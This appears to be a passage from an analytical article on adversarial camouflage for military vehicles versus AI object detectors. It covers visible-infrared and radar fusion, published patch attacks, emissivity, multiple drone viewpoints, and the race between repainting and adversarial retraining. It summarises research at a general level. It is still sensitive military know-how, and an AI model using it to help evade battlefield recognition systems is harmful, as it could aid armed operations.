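Visible paint has a limited effect on a thermal camera, and less on radar. Suppose a pattern hides a truck from a visible-light detector 80% of the time, and a thermal detector misses the same truck 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, a system that raises an alarm when either detector finds the truck misses it 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2). A system that requires both to agree misses it 84% of the time, which is worse than either detector alone. The second system has fewer false alarms, so its operator would have to choose between reducing false alarms and resisting camouflage.

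Van Lier and colleagues' results with digital patterns give some support for using different sensors. Their pattern for visible light had little effect on two infrared detectors, but it was not designed to affect infrared images.

*CDUPatch* (2025) describes a single patch designed to fool detectors that combine visible and infrared pictures of vehicles. In digital tests on four sets of images, it fooled detectors more often than a random patch and three earlier attacks did. It also worked against detectors that its designers had not used to create it. These results show that one patch can fool a detector that uses both kinds of picture, but not that a real patch would do so outdoors.

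A physical patch has to control the heat it radiates as well as its colour. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a surface radiates heat at a rate of εσT⁴ per square metre, where T is its absolute temperature, σ is a constant and ε is its emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the material. At the same temperature, a surface with an emissivity of 0.9 radiates 50% more heat than one with 0.6. *MEC-Patch* (2026) uses this law to make a pattern's visible and infrared appearance consistent, and reports that the patch deceives leading visible-infrared detectors under varying environmental conditions. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) is another recent example of such an attack.

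These attacks all pair visible light with infrared, so they don't show how well a pattern would work against a camera combined with radar. Radar would add information that paint barely affects, including an estimate of the vehicle's projected outline from its radar shadow. But in Shaya's tests, a radar network lost most of its accuracy in new scenes, even without camouflage.

Motion is another cue, because a truck driving past still trees stands out whatever its colour. Software can use motion to locate a truck, but military trucks move in much the same way as civilian lorries, and motion does not help it find parked trucks.

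A pattern's weakest angle matters more when the recogniser has a second viewpoint. In the earlier invented example, pattern B hid the truck from the front, the rear and above, but not from the side. A single drone might approach from an angle where the pattern works, but two drones in different places are more likely to capture a side view. They could also show parts of the truck that a net hides from only one direction. A second viewpoint helps less against patterns designed for the worst angle, such as Lou and colleagues'.

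### How fast each side could respond

Experts discussing the striped trucks in Ukraine expect a cycle in which one side repaints its trucks and the other retrains its recognition models in response. Published experiments measure parts of this cycle, but not how long a full round takes in a war.

Camouflage designers need images of their own side's vehicles and a detector to design against. Liang and colleagues used 20,000 simulated images from many angles and distances, with YOLOv3 as the detector. A simulator can produce such images without real photographs if it has a suitable 3D model. Fang and colleagues avoid the 3D model by editing real photographs, but their patterns are specific to one view. Access to the enemy's current detector is harder to get, so designers may have to use public models and rely on the patterns transferring to the enemy's detector.

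The side that retrains needs correctly labelled examples of a new paint to adapt to it specifically. It can photograph vehicles as they appear, or put similar patterns on simulated ones. Adversarial training needs no pictures of the enemy's pattern because it generates its own attacks. PBCAT training took Li and colleagues 44 hours for Faster R-CNN and 48 for DN-DETR on eight gaming graphics cards. These times exclude training the network they started from, which was already adversarially trained. They did not apply the method to YOLO detectors because no adversarially trained starting network was available for those detectors.

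A smaller adjustment may sometimes be enough. Mummadi and colleagues retrained only the settings that rescale signals between a network's layers, and accuracy on blurred photographs rose from 43% to 77%. They trained and tested on the same kind of blur, so the result shows how a network might adapt to a change it has already seen but doesn't show whether it would handle a new one.

In Li and colleagues' tests, two kinds of patch computed against an ordinary Faster R-CNN lowered its average precision to 31.7% and 54.4%, but the same patches left the version retrained with PBCAT at 90.9% and 86.3%. AdvPatch, designed against the PBCAT version, lowered that version's average precision to 77.6%. The patches were of different kinds, but the results suggest that retraining helps most when the other side can't obtain the new model and keeps using its old pattern.

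Keeping the model secret offers only partial protection. When patches computed on one PBCAT detector were tried on another, average precision ranged from 60% to 83%. An opponent could therefore retrain a public detector with PBCAT and compute patches on it as a stand-in for the secret model.

The speed of painting matters too. Suppose, using invented figures, that an army repaints its trucks at a steady rate over 14 days, and the other side needs 12 days to collect pictures, retrain its detector and update its drones. If the update makes the paint useless, then on average only 43% of the trucks had the new paint during the 12 days it worked. Painting all the trucks before any of them appeared near the front would give the opponent no early examples. Predictions about which side would stay ahead depend on how long a unit takes to repaint its vehicles, how many pictures of new paint a military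 detector needs, and how long it takes to test an update and load it onto drones. Neither the pattern designers nor Li and colleagues measured these.
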